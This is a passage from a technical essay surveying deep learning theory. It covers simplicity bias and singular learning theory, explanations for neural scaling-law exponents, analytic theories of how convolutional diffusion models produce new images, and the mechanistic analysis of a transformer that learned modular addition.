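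Larger networks seem to have a similar bias. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until a network fit its training data, and the networks they found this way generalised about as well as trained ones. If that holds widely, most weights that fit the data also generalise, so gradient descent can find weights that generalise without specially favouring them. He also cites evidence that larger language models more strongly favour sequences of lower *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. He calls the reason for this an open question.

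Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of individual functions to generalisation without a further assumption. Classical theory proves that small classes of functions generalise, whether or not the functions in them are simple. The new accounts rely on the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe it. The family sin(αx), for instance, has only one adjustable number but is so flexible that the classical guarantees don't apply to it. Compression bounds are valid for any data, but they are tight only if compressible functions fit the data.

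Wilson is clearly right that deep learning doesn't contradict existing theory. But we can't derive good or bad generalisation from a framework that is equally consistent with both. To derive how well a network generalises, someone would have to use its architecture and learning rule to calculate which functions it tends to learn, and then show that this tendency suits the data.

### Singular learning theory

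For Bayesian learning, Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes this preference with a formula. A Bayesian learner begins with a spread of probability over all possible weights and multiplies the probability of each setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on n examples. The total that remains in a region of weights measures how strongly the learner favours that region. The *free energy* F is minus the logarithm of this total, so a lower F means a more favoured region. When n is large,

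F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ, the *learning coefficient*, describes how much room there is near that minimum. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of L shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε approaches zero. The formula follows because weights with a loss more than about 1/n above L contribute little to the total. The remaining weights fill a volume of about n^(−λ), so the total is about e^(−nL)n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is nL + λ log n.

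For one weight with loss w², the loss is below ε on an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. With d such weights, λ is d/2, as in classical statistics, where every weight adds ½ log n to the free energy. A network usually has many weight settings that give the same function, so λ can be much smaller. In the two-weight network f(x) = bax, the settings with ab = 3 form a curve. The loss rises as we move off the curve but not along it, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights. λ is the same everywhere on the curve, whereas sharpness varies.

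Suppose one solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 100, and a more accurate one has L = 0.49 and λ = 300. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 5,921 and 7,663, so the learner favours the less accurate solution. With a million examples, they are about 501,400 and 494,100, so it favours the more accurate one. The preference switches at around 250,000 examples. When two solutions have equal loss, the learner favours the one with lower λ, which gives "simpler" a definite meaning that doesn't depend on how we label the weights.

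Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for some models, including deep linear networks of any depth and, in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025), a widely used family of statistical models. For a language model they have to estimate it. The estimator described in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) draws random weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and measures how far the average loss rises:

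λ̂ = nβ(average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

The constant β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. For the loss w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ), so the formula correctly gives ½. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have used refined estimates of this kind to track how attention heads (the parts of a transformer language model that combine information from different tokens) specialise during training. The estimates need careful tuning, though, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that the sampling is not guaranteed to have converged.

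Singular learning theory thus derives generalisation for Bayesian learners and for models whose λ we can calculate. For a large language model, we measure λ on the finished network, so using it to describe that network is characterisation rather than derivation. Engineers also train networks by gradient descent, which doesn't sample weights in proportion to their Bayesian probability. Watanabe's theorem therefore doesn't establish that gradient descent will favour low λ as strongly as a Bayesian learner does.

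### No free lunch

All these accounts depend on properties of the data. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and training reveals three of the labels. Two labellings fit those three labels, and they differ on the fourth input. If both are equally likely, every learner has a 50% chance of predicting the fourth label correctly. The *no-free-lunch theorems* generalise this by showing that, averaged over all possible labellings, no learner does better than any other on inputs it has not seen. Nearly all of those labellings look like the random ones that Zhang and colleagues used.

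Photographs and text are evidently not like that, but people disagree about how to state the difference. Wilson suggests that naturally occurring data favour low Kolmogorov complexity, as networks do. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that a claim as broad as "the world is simple" explains much. They also consider whether the way people collect and sort data helps to create simple patterns, and whether each field needs its own assumption.

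The example with ten wrong labels relied on such an assumption, because the correct label was the strong feature. If it had instead been the sign of one of the million weak features, the same model, with the same preference for small weights, would still have fitted all 100 training examples but done hardly better than chance on new ones. We could state the assumption easily because we invented the data. Nobody has a comparably simple statement for photographs and text, which is why some theorists now want a theory of data as well as one of networks.

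## Predicting how fast loss falls with more data

The power laws that relate a network's loss to its size, data and computation, the earlier example of characterisation, go by the name of *neural scaling laws*. For the amount of training text, the usual formula also includes a constant:

L(D) = E + B·D^(−α)

Here D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant E is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however much text the model is trained on, partly because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how fast it falls as D grows. With α = 0.1, ten times the data cuts the reducible loss by about a fifth, since 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79. Halving it takes 1,024 times the data with α = 0.1, but only about twelve times with α = 0.28.

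Both values are close to published ones. Jared Kaplan and colleagues obtained 0.095 from language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.28 in 2022. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, suggest that the first figure is too low because Kaplan's formula implicitly sets E to zero. For example, if the true law were L = 2 + D^(−0.3), with D in some convenient unit, the loss would be 3 at D = 1, 2.50 at D = 10 and 2.25 at D = 100. Someone who assumed that E is zero would measure an exponent of 0.08 over the first tenfold increase in D and 0.05 over the second, instead of the true 0.3.

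Even with E included, the exponent is hard to estimate precisely. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted Hoffmann's data separately for each model size and got exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The exponents also changed with the range of data included in the fit.

The fits are still useful for planning. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so an engineer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. According to Kaplan's fit, an engineer with ten times the budget should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times the text. According to Hoffmann's, both should increase about 3.2 times. Barkeshli and colleagues trained a single set of two-layer transformers that read only 100 tokens at a time. They got roughly Hoffmann's answer when they counted all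 the weights and roughly Kaplan's when they left the embedding layer out of the count.

A fit lets engineers extrapolate from small training runs to large ones, but it doesn't explain why α has the value it does. Engineers therefore can't calculate α for a new kind of data without training models on it, or tell from the fit where the curve will bend away from the power law.

### Where a power law could come from

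One proposed geometric explanation assumes that the inputs lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, a *manifold*, inside the much larger space of possible inputs. If D training examples are spread over this surface, neighbouring examples are about D^(−1/d) apart. A model that copies the answer of the nearest training example makes an error proportional to that distance, provided the right answer varies smoothly, so its squared error falls as D^(−2/d). With 20 dimensions, the exponent α is 0.1. Better ways of interpolating between examples change the 2 in this formula, but the error still falls slowly when d is large. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious manifold.

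A second explanation starts from the idea that a model has to learn many separate skills or facts, some of which it needs far more often than others. Its exponent takes only a few lines to derive. Let the kth most common skill occur with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive constant, and suppose the model learns a skill once it has met it some fixed number of times. After D tokens, it has met the kth skill about D·k^(−(1+a)) times, up to a constant. It has therefore learned the first K skills, where

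K ∝ D^(1/(1+a))

If each missing skill costs the same whenever it is needed, the reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills after the Kth. That sum is roughly proportional to K^(−a), so

L − E ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

If a = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/k². With a hundred times the data, the model then learns ten times as many skills and its reducible loss falls to a tenth, so α = ½. An α of 0.1 requires a = 1/9, which means that rare skills together matter nearly as much as common ones.

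The derivation is sound, but it assumes one power law to derive another, and the assumed one still needs an explanation. Word frequencies do follow a power law, known as Zipf's law, but skills are harder to count than words. If a researcher chooses *a* to match the measured loss, the formula no longer predicts anything.

A third explanation uses the modes of the data. In the kernel theory of wide networks, n examples are enough to learn roughly the n strongest modes. If the strength of the i-th mode and its squared coefficient in the target both fall as i^(−(1+a)), the test error falls as n^(−a). *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) solves a related model with random nonlinear features, in the limit of many examples and many weights. In this model, the data's spectrum follows a power law only over a limited range of modes, and the loss curve bends and levels off once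 those modes are learned.

The fourth explanation concerns the size of the model rather than the amount of data. A network may represent more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The features' vectors must then overlap and interfere with each other. For random vectors with m entries, the squared overlap averages 1/m, so doubling m halves the interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that when superposition is strong, the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When superposition is weak, the frequencies determine the exponent, as in the skills argument. They report that four families of open language models have strong superposition and match the 1/m prediction.

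### An exponent from the statistics of text

Testing an explanation based on data requires measuring the relevant property of the data and predicting α from it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tried this with two properties of text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. For every pair of tokens, they tabulated how much more or less often than chance the two occur exactly n places apart. The strongest mode of this table weakens roughly as n^(−β). The second is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. The *conditional entropy* Hₙ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens. It falls towards a limit as n grows, and they assumed that its distance from the limit shrinks as n^(−γ).

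A model with little data can't distinguish weak correlations from accidents of sampling. The sampling noise in D tokens is proportional to 1/√D, so a correlation across n tokens becomes visible when n^(−β) exceeds roughly 1/√D. The longest context the model can use is therefore

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining loss comes mostly from what it can't yet see. That part is proportional to n*^(−γ), so

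α = γ/(2β)

For one of their datasets, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so doubling the usable context takes 2^(1.76) ≈ 3.4 times the data and cuts the reducible loss by about 20 per cent.

That dataset was TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each. Most were GPT-2-style models with about 98 million weights, though some trained on WikiText had up to 600 million. They also trained LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. The table compares the predicted exponents with those from the GPT-2-style models, using the eight smallest training sets from each collection.

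| Text | β | γ | Predicted α | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.172–0.198 | 0.173–0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.116–0.166 | 0.147–0.161 |

The predictions are good, and they correctly give TinyStories the larger exponent. Adding four more points lowers the measured range for TinyStories to 0.149–0.175. Under the theory, the match should eventually fail, because n* approaches the models' maximum context length.

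A more detailed test plotted loss against D separately for each context length n. The curves differ greatly, but they should coincide after D is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They mostly did, but for the LLaMA-style models they coincided best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula would give α = 0.25, yet the loss of those models still fell at a rate compatible with the original prediction of α = 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

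They did not adjust any parameter to fit the curve of loss against data. But counting long sequences of tokens directly requires far too much text, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models given different amounts of context. The prediction therefore includes a measurement from trained networks, which a strict standard would rule out. This is a fairly minor problem, because γ is a property of the text, and different architectures gave consistent values, as did a method that counts sequences instead of training a network. The estimate for WikiText is less reliable because its central value comes from only three points.

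The exponents in the table also come from straight-line fits that do not subtract an irreducible loss, so we can't compare them directly with Hoffmann's 0.28. Even with the largest datasets, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current language models can read more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations start to fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so if the formula is right, the loss curve should change slope when models have enough data to use longer contexts. Checking for that change would be a useful test of the formula.

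### Scaling without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 lines and generated sequences by stepping repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the network of points nor the sequences contained a power law. When they trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point, the loss still fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. The best exponential fit had about 24 times as large a squared error as the power law.

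A program that only counts how often each step occurs has an exponent of 1, because of ordinary sampling error. The transformer's lower exponent presumably reflects how it learns, though Barkeshli and colleagues warn that their results on random graphs depended on a careful search for training settings.

They then made the data gradually more like language, starting with text generated from the frequencies of word pairs, then using text generated by transformers with one and two layers, and finally real web pages. The data exponent fell only from 0.55 to 0.41, while the exponent for model size fell from 0.98 to 0.50. In these experiments, the complexity of the text affected the benefit of a larger model more than the benefit of more data.

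The data exponent may also depend on the training recipe. For two-layer transformers trained on web text, it averaged 0.51 under standard settings and 0.41 under μP, a method for keeping learning rates suitable as width changes. But the two sets of runs also used different context lengths and batch sizes, so we can't attribute the difference to μP.

### An exponent from the output layer

Liu and colleagues (2026) derived an exponent from the last step of a language model, with almost no assumptions about the data. The final layer gives each token i a score yᵢ, and the *softmax* function converts the scores into probabilities, e^(yᵢ)/Σⱼe^(yⱼ). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. The derivation assumes that the right distribution is *peaked*, meaning that one token is usually almost certain to come next.

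A version with two candidate tokens shows how it works. Suppose the model already ranks the right token first and only needs to become more confident, which it does by multiplying its scores by a growing number s. If the right token leads by a gap g before this multiplication, the loss is log(1 + e^(−sg)). This is tiny unless g is smaller than about 1/s. If the gaps in different contexts are spread evenly near zero, the proportion of contexts with such a small gap is itself proportional to 1/s. The average loss is therefore c/s for some constant c, and its slope is −c/s². Gradient descent raises s at a rate proportional to the size of that slope:

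ds/dt = c/s²

Rearranging gives s² ds = c dt, and integrating from a small initial s gives s³ ≈ 3ct. So s grows as t^(1/3), and the loss, c/s, falls as t^(−1/3). The model needs eight times as much training to halve its reducible loss. If it sees each token once, at a constant learning rate and batch size, training time is proportional to the amount of data, so α = 1/3.

Liu and colleagues used a method from statistical physics to obtain the same result for many tokens. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training. After they subtracted a fitted constant from each model's losses, the losses fell with exponents very close to 1/3, and models of different sizes followed nearly the same curve. Results were similar for Olmo, another family of models.

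The derivation explains only part of this match. In the Pythia models, the spread of the scores at first grew with an exponent close to 1/3, but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues think the weights were changing direction by then, and they have only a heuristic argument for that case. The law also requires s to be well above one threshold and well below another. With random scores, they put the lower threshold at about 4.55, and they estimate that the upper one is at least 6.87 for real text, so the range of s that meets both conditions may be narrow.

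Unlike Cagnetta and colleagues' exponent, this one doesn't depend on the text. Both theories can be right because they describe different experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues trained on each limited dataset many times over, looking for the lowest loss it allowed. Liu and colleagues studied how quickly the loss falls during training, usually on fresh data. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula also doesn't apply to every architecture. They expect shallow networks and kernel methods to learn more slowly than it predicts, and they cite artificial hierarchical data on which convolutional networks do better than the same reasoning would allow.

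In April 2026, Simon and colleagues judged that no framework could yet predict the exponents robustly, even taking into account the work on text statistics, which they describe as recent progress. They regard such predictions as the decisive test of any theory of scaling. They also say that the observed exponents don't look like simple fractions, which is hard to reconcile with a general value of 1/3.

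The measured exponents may also change as training methods improve. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that small models often have enough weights to represent a better solution than the one training finds. They suggest that the power law in model size might disappear if each model size were trained with the best optimiser and settings for it.

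## Predicting the pictures an image generator will make

A scaling exponent describes a model's average performance. For some small image generators, theorists can predict individual outputs, pixel by pixel.

These generators are *diffusion models*, networks that turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. Engineers make the training data by adding noise to ordinary images. If x is the list of pixel values in a clean image and z is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with variance 1, the noisy image is

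y = ax + σz, with a² + σ² = 1

The image is intact at σ = 0 and pure noise at σ = 1. The network estimates x from y and σ, with squared error as its loss. When the noise is strong, many clean images could have produced the same y, so the best estimate is a blurred average of them.

To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and runs the network to get an estimate. It then moves the picture a small step towards the estimate, lowers σ slightly and repeats. The version relevant here adds no further randomness, so the starting noise fully determines the final picture.

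Researchers often describe such a network as learning the *score*, the direction in which a small change to y would raise y's probability fastest. The score equals (a × best estimate − y)/σ², so learning to estimate clean images and learning the score are the same task.

### Why a perfect network would only copy

For a finite set of training images x₁, x₂, …, a closed form gives the estimate with the lowest possible loss. It is a weighted average of the training images:

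estimate = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − axᵢ‖²/2σ²)

The weights add up to 1, and wᵢ is the probability that y is a noisy version of image i. As σ falls, nearly all the weight goes to the training image closest to y. The picture moves towards that image, which increases the image's weight further, until the picture is an exact copy of it.

Suppose there are only two training images, one all black (every pixel is −1) and one all white (every pixel is 1). If the pixels of y add up to S, the formula gives every pixel the same estimate, tanh(aS/σ²). With S = 1, the noisy image is slightly closer to white than to black, and the estimate rises from 0.29 at σ = 0.96 to 0.73 at σ = 0.8 and 0.98 at σ = 0.6. S also grows as the image moves towards the estimate, so the whole image turns white.

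Diffusion models can make pictures that are far from anything in their training data. Kamb and Ganguli point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) that this originality must come from the models failing to reach the minimum of the loss. A theory therefore has to explain why this failure produces sensible new pictures, since most ways of getting the score wrong would presumably produce rubbish.

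### Building pictures from patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They assumed that this design limits the network in two ways. Under *locality*, the network estimates each pixel from only a small patch of the noisy image around it. Under *equivariance*, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers had long seen both as mere technical limitations and had not connected them with creativity.

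Kamb and Ganguli then solved for the best estimate that obeys both limits. For the pixel at position p, it is

estimate at p = Σ_q w_q c_q, with w_q proportional to exp(−‖y_p − aq‖²/2σ²)

Here y_p is the patch of the noisy image centred on p. The sum runs over every patch q of that size, from every position in every training image, and c_q is the central pixel of q. This is the copying formula with patches in place of whole images. Each pixel's value moves towards the central pixel values of the training patches that best match its surroundings, and pixels far apart can match patches from different training images.

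Both limits contribute, because equivariance alone would let the formula produce only shifted copies of the training images, while locality alone would let it mix different images but keep each patch in its original position. The formula also needs a correction at the borders. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, which allows them to detect the edge, so patches at the edge of the picture draw only on training patches from the same edge.

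In the black-and-white example, suppose the patches are 3 by 3 pixels and the picture wraps around at its borders. The estimate for each pixel is still tanh(aS/σ²), but S is now the sum over the nine pixels in the patch centred on it. One region can have positive sums and turn white while another has negative sums and turns black. In a finished picture, every pixel must have the majority colour of its patch.

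A lone black pixel on a white background breaks this rule, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are white. So does a black square, because the patch around a corner pixel contains only four black pixels. But a 4 × 4 black square with its corners removed obeys the rule, because the patch around each of its pixels contains at least five black ones. Vertical stripes are allowed if each is at least two pixels wide. With a training set of two pictures, these stripes alone give about 4.9 million possible 32 × 32 pictures.

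The rule is similar for real images. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, every pixel in the final picture equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the area around that pixel. They call the result a patch mosaic.

Generating a mosaic requires only the training images and a patch size, with no weights or gradient descent. (*Efficient and Training Free Single Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar closed form to make new pictures from a single image.) The derivation assumes that training finds the best estimate the two limits allow, and it doesn't use the learning rule.

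### Comparing the pictures one by one

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two convolutional networks without attention heads. One was an eight-layer ResNet, in which each output pixel can depend on at most a 17 × 17 region of the input. The other was a U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it, so each output pixel can depend on the whole image. They trained the networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrities' faces, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels).

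They then gave the formula and each network the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the resulting pairs of pictures. The table gives the median r², which measures how closely the pixel values match, with 1 being a perfect match. The last column gives the copying formula's score.

| Training images | Network | Patch formula | Copying formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
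| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

For the U-Net trained on faces, the table uses the version with only locality, because adding equivariance lowers the score to 0.85. Eyes and mouths are always in about the same place in these photographs, and a U-Net can detect a pixel's position from the picture's distant borders.

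Predicting individual pictures is a harder test than predicting an average, such as the test error, because many different theories can give the right average. In the two-image example, a theory that treated each copy as a coin toss would correctly predict that half the pictures are black, without predicting any one of them. To predict each picture, a theory must correctly describe what the network does with that particular noise, and each new sample tests it again. A colour picture of this size contains 3,072 numbers, but neighbouring pixels are too similar for each number to count as a separate test. The CIFAR-10 results are the most impressive because the copying formula does badly there, whereas on FashionMNIST it already scores 0.80 with the U-Net.

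The theory also predicts mistakes. The networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula often produced the same mistakes from the same noise. In the last stages, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg whether or not there are already two legs elsewhere.

The networks in the table took 150 steps to make a picture, while the formula took 20. When both took 20, the U-Net's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.90 to 0.82, and nobody has explained why.

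A bigger concern is that Kamb and Ganguli had no way to predict the patch size, which has to shrink as the noise falls. At each noise level, they tried a range of sizes and kept the one that best matched the trained network. The match is still evidence for the theory, because a handful of patch sizes can't encode 100 pictures. But because the sizes were measured from the trained network, the result falls just short of a first-principles explanation. The abstract of a later talk by Kamb, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, nevertheless describes it as one.

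### Where locality comes from

A U-Net can use the whole picture, so its architecture doesn't force it to rely on small patches. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that this reliance comes from the training images.

Researchers measured how much a network's estimate for one pixel changes when each pixel of the input changes. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a transformer relied on similar neighbourhoods of pixels at each noise level, even though attention lets a transformer combine information from any two parts of the picture. Both networks' neighbourhoods resembled those of the *Wiener filter*, the best linear estimator. When noise of variance v is added to the images, this filter keeps a fraction λ/(λ + v) of each mode of the data, where λ is the variance of that mode.

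An example with two neighbouring pixels shows how locality follows from this. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The modes are their sum and difference, each divided by √2, with variances 1.8 and 0.2. When the noise variance v is 1, the best estimate of the first pixel is 0.40 times its own noisy value plus 0.24 times its neighbour's. At v = 0.01, these weights are 0.97 and 0.02. The best estimate therefore gives the neighbour substantial weight only when the noise is strong, whatever the network's architecture.

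*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) proves a more general result for Gaussian signals whose variance falls with frequency f as Cf^(−α). If the noise has variance v, the best filter keeps a fraction C/(C + vf^α) of each frequency, which makes it local. When α = 2, cutting v to a quarter doubles the frequency at which the filter keeps half the signal, so the neighbourhood it uses becomes roughly half as wide.

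Lukoianov and colleagues also tested whether changing the training images would change which pixels the network used to estimate each pixel. They added a faint W, in a random colour, to every image in CIFAR-10 and trained a new U-Net. Because all the pixels in the W now varied together, the estimate for a pixel in the W came to depend on the rest of the letter, including distant parts. On centred photographs of faces, the pixels that each estimate depended on followed features such as the eyes and differed from one estimated pixel to the next.

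They then replaced Kamb and Ganguli's measured squares with neighbourhoods calculated from the Wiener filter, keeping only the pixels whose weight was above a chosen threshold. The table shows the average r² between each prediction and the output of a trained U-Net without attention. The last row compares that U-Net with a second one trained from different starting weights.

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ faces | MNIST |
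|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second trained U-Net | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The new formula does best and needs no patch sizes from a trained network, so it is closer to a first-principles explanation. But on MNIST it is still far less accurate than a second trained network. Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores much lower here than they reported, and the copying formula scores −0.55 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.4 in the earlier test. The two groups used different networks and numbers of steps, and they may have calculated r² differently, so it is safer to compare scores within each table than between them.

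### Different networks, nearly the same picture

Separately trained networks often turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, which is another reason to look to the data for an explanation. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) found this in both U-Nets and transformers, across different training methods and ways of generating the pictures. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, cite evidence that it happens even when two networks train on subsets of the data with no images in common, in which case they cannot be copying the same training images.

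The Wiener filter may partly explain this. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, from the Kempner Institute, gives the filter's explicit formula for the final picture in terms of the starting noise. The amount of each mode in the picture is its amount in the noise multiplied by the mode's standard deviation in the data. Two large random subsets of a dataset have nearly the same modes and standard deviations, so the formula would give nearly the same picture for both. This can't be the full explanation, because in the table above a second network predicts a trained network's pictures much better than the Wiener filter does.

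The statistics of the images alone also can't explain why networks don't copy. The copying formula comes from the same images and achieves a lower training loss, so something about the network or its training must keep it from that solution. Levine and Weiss (2026) showed how much the architecture matters in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and had each generate images from the same starting noise. The standard design, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it, produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four shrinking stages, which let each output pixel depend on a larger area, the network mostly copied training images. With two, it produced badly distorted faces.

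Features of the architecture other than locality also mattered. Two other variants drew on the same area as the standard design, but one had fewer channels (parallel sets of filters) and made blurry faces. The other wrapped the image around at its borders and ignored where features belonged. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model works only if its architecture suits the images. This is compatible with the agreement between networks, since engineers had probably already selected those networks' architectures for producing good pictures.

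In the revised summary of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues still argue that the architecture's main role is to capture locality already present in the data. I think they are probably right about the shape of the neighbourhoods, at least in networks that can use the whole picture. The small ResNet is an exception because its architecture limits how much of the picture it can use. Neither account yet explains, starting from the learning rule, why a flexible network stops short of copying its training images.

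Niedoba and colleagues showed that the rival patch formulas belong to one family. They improved three of the formulas by replacing the hard edges of the patches with gradual weights fitted to a trained network's outputs. This makes the predictions more accurate, but the formulas now rely partly on fitting to data, as Balmer's formula for hydrogen's spectral lines did, and less on first principles.

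### Larger image generators

These tests used pictures of at most 64 × 64 pixels. Unlike the networks tested, large text-to-image models rely heavily on attention, take written prompts, and usually work on a compressed version of the image. The patch formula can handle only simple labels such as "frog", for which it uses only patches from frog images. It also requires a lot of computation for large datasets. Without labels to narrow the search, even CIFAR-10 has about 51 million patches to compare with each pixel's surroundings at every step.

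The results for the U-Net with attention suggest what the theory is missing. Kamb and Ganguli's prediction reused the patch sizes measured on the ResNet and no measurements from this network, yet it scored 0.77. In the most common type of result, the network's picture resembled the predicted mosaic but contained a recognisable object, often against a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of how attention turns the mosaic into an object.

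## A small network that learned modular addition

Researchers have worked out in detail what a small network with attention does on a much simpler task than generating images. They did this by examining the inner workings of a trained network, and theorists then derived some of the findings.

The task is addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. There are only p² possible pairs of numbers, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

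In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks such as modular addition first memorise the training questions and fail on the test questions. Then, long after training accuracy has reached 100 per cent, test accuracy suddenly rises. They called this late rise *grokking*.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied modular addition with p = 113. They trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 questions. They also used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon answered every training question correctly, but it did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

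### Adding by rotation

The trained network turns each number a into the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and since a full turn changes nothing, the sum is automatically modulo p.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it has to combine them with the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

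and the matching one for sin(A + B). With p = 7 and k = 1, the number 5 becomes an angle of 257 degrees and 4 becomes 206 degrees. The identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22. That is the cosine of 103 degrees, the angle for 2. These products are impossible for a linear network, but attention and ReLU neurons can approximate them.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches 1 only when c is correct, and adds up the scores from several frequencies. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, with equal weight on each frequency, the scores are:

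| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency would be enough to pick out the right answer, but only by a small margin. When p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. At frequency 14, for example, the highest-scoring wrong answers are those off by 8. At frequency 35, those answers score −0.99, so using both frequencies rules them out. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

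### Testing the description

The network produces 113 scores for each question, about 1.4 million in total. A sum of five cosine waves, each with one fitted constant, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these scores.

Nanda and colleagues also tested this explanation by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each built from waves of a single frequency, raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. When they blocked the part of the neurons' activity that carries the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

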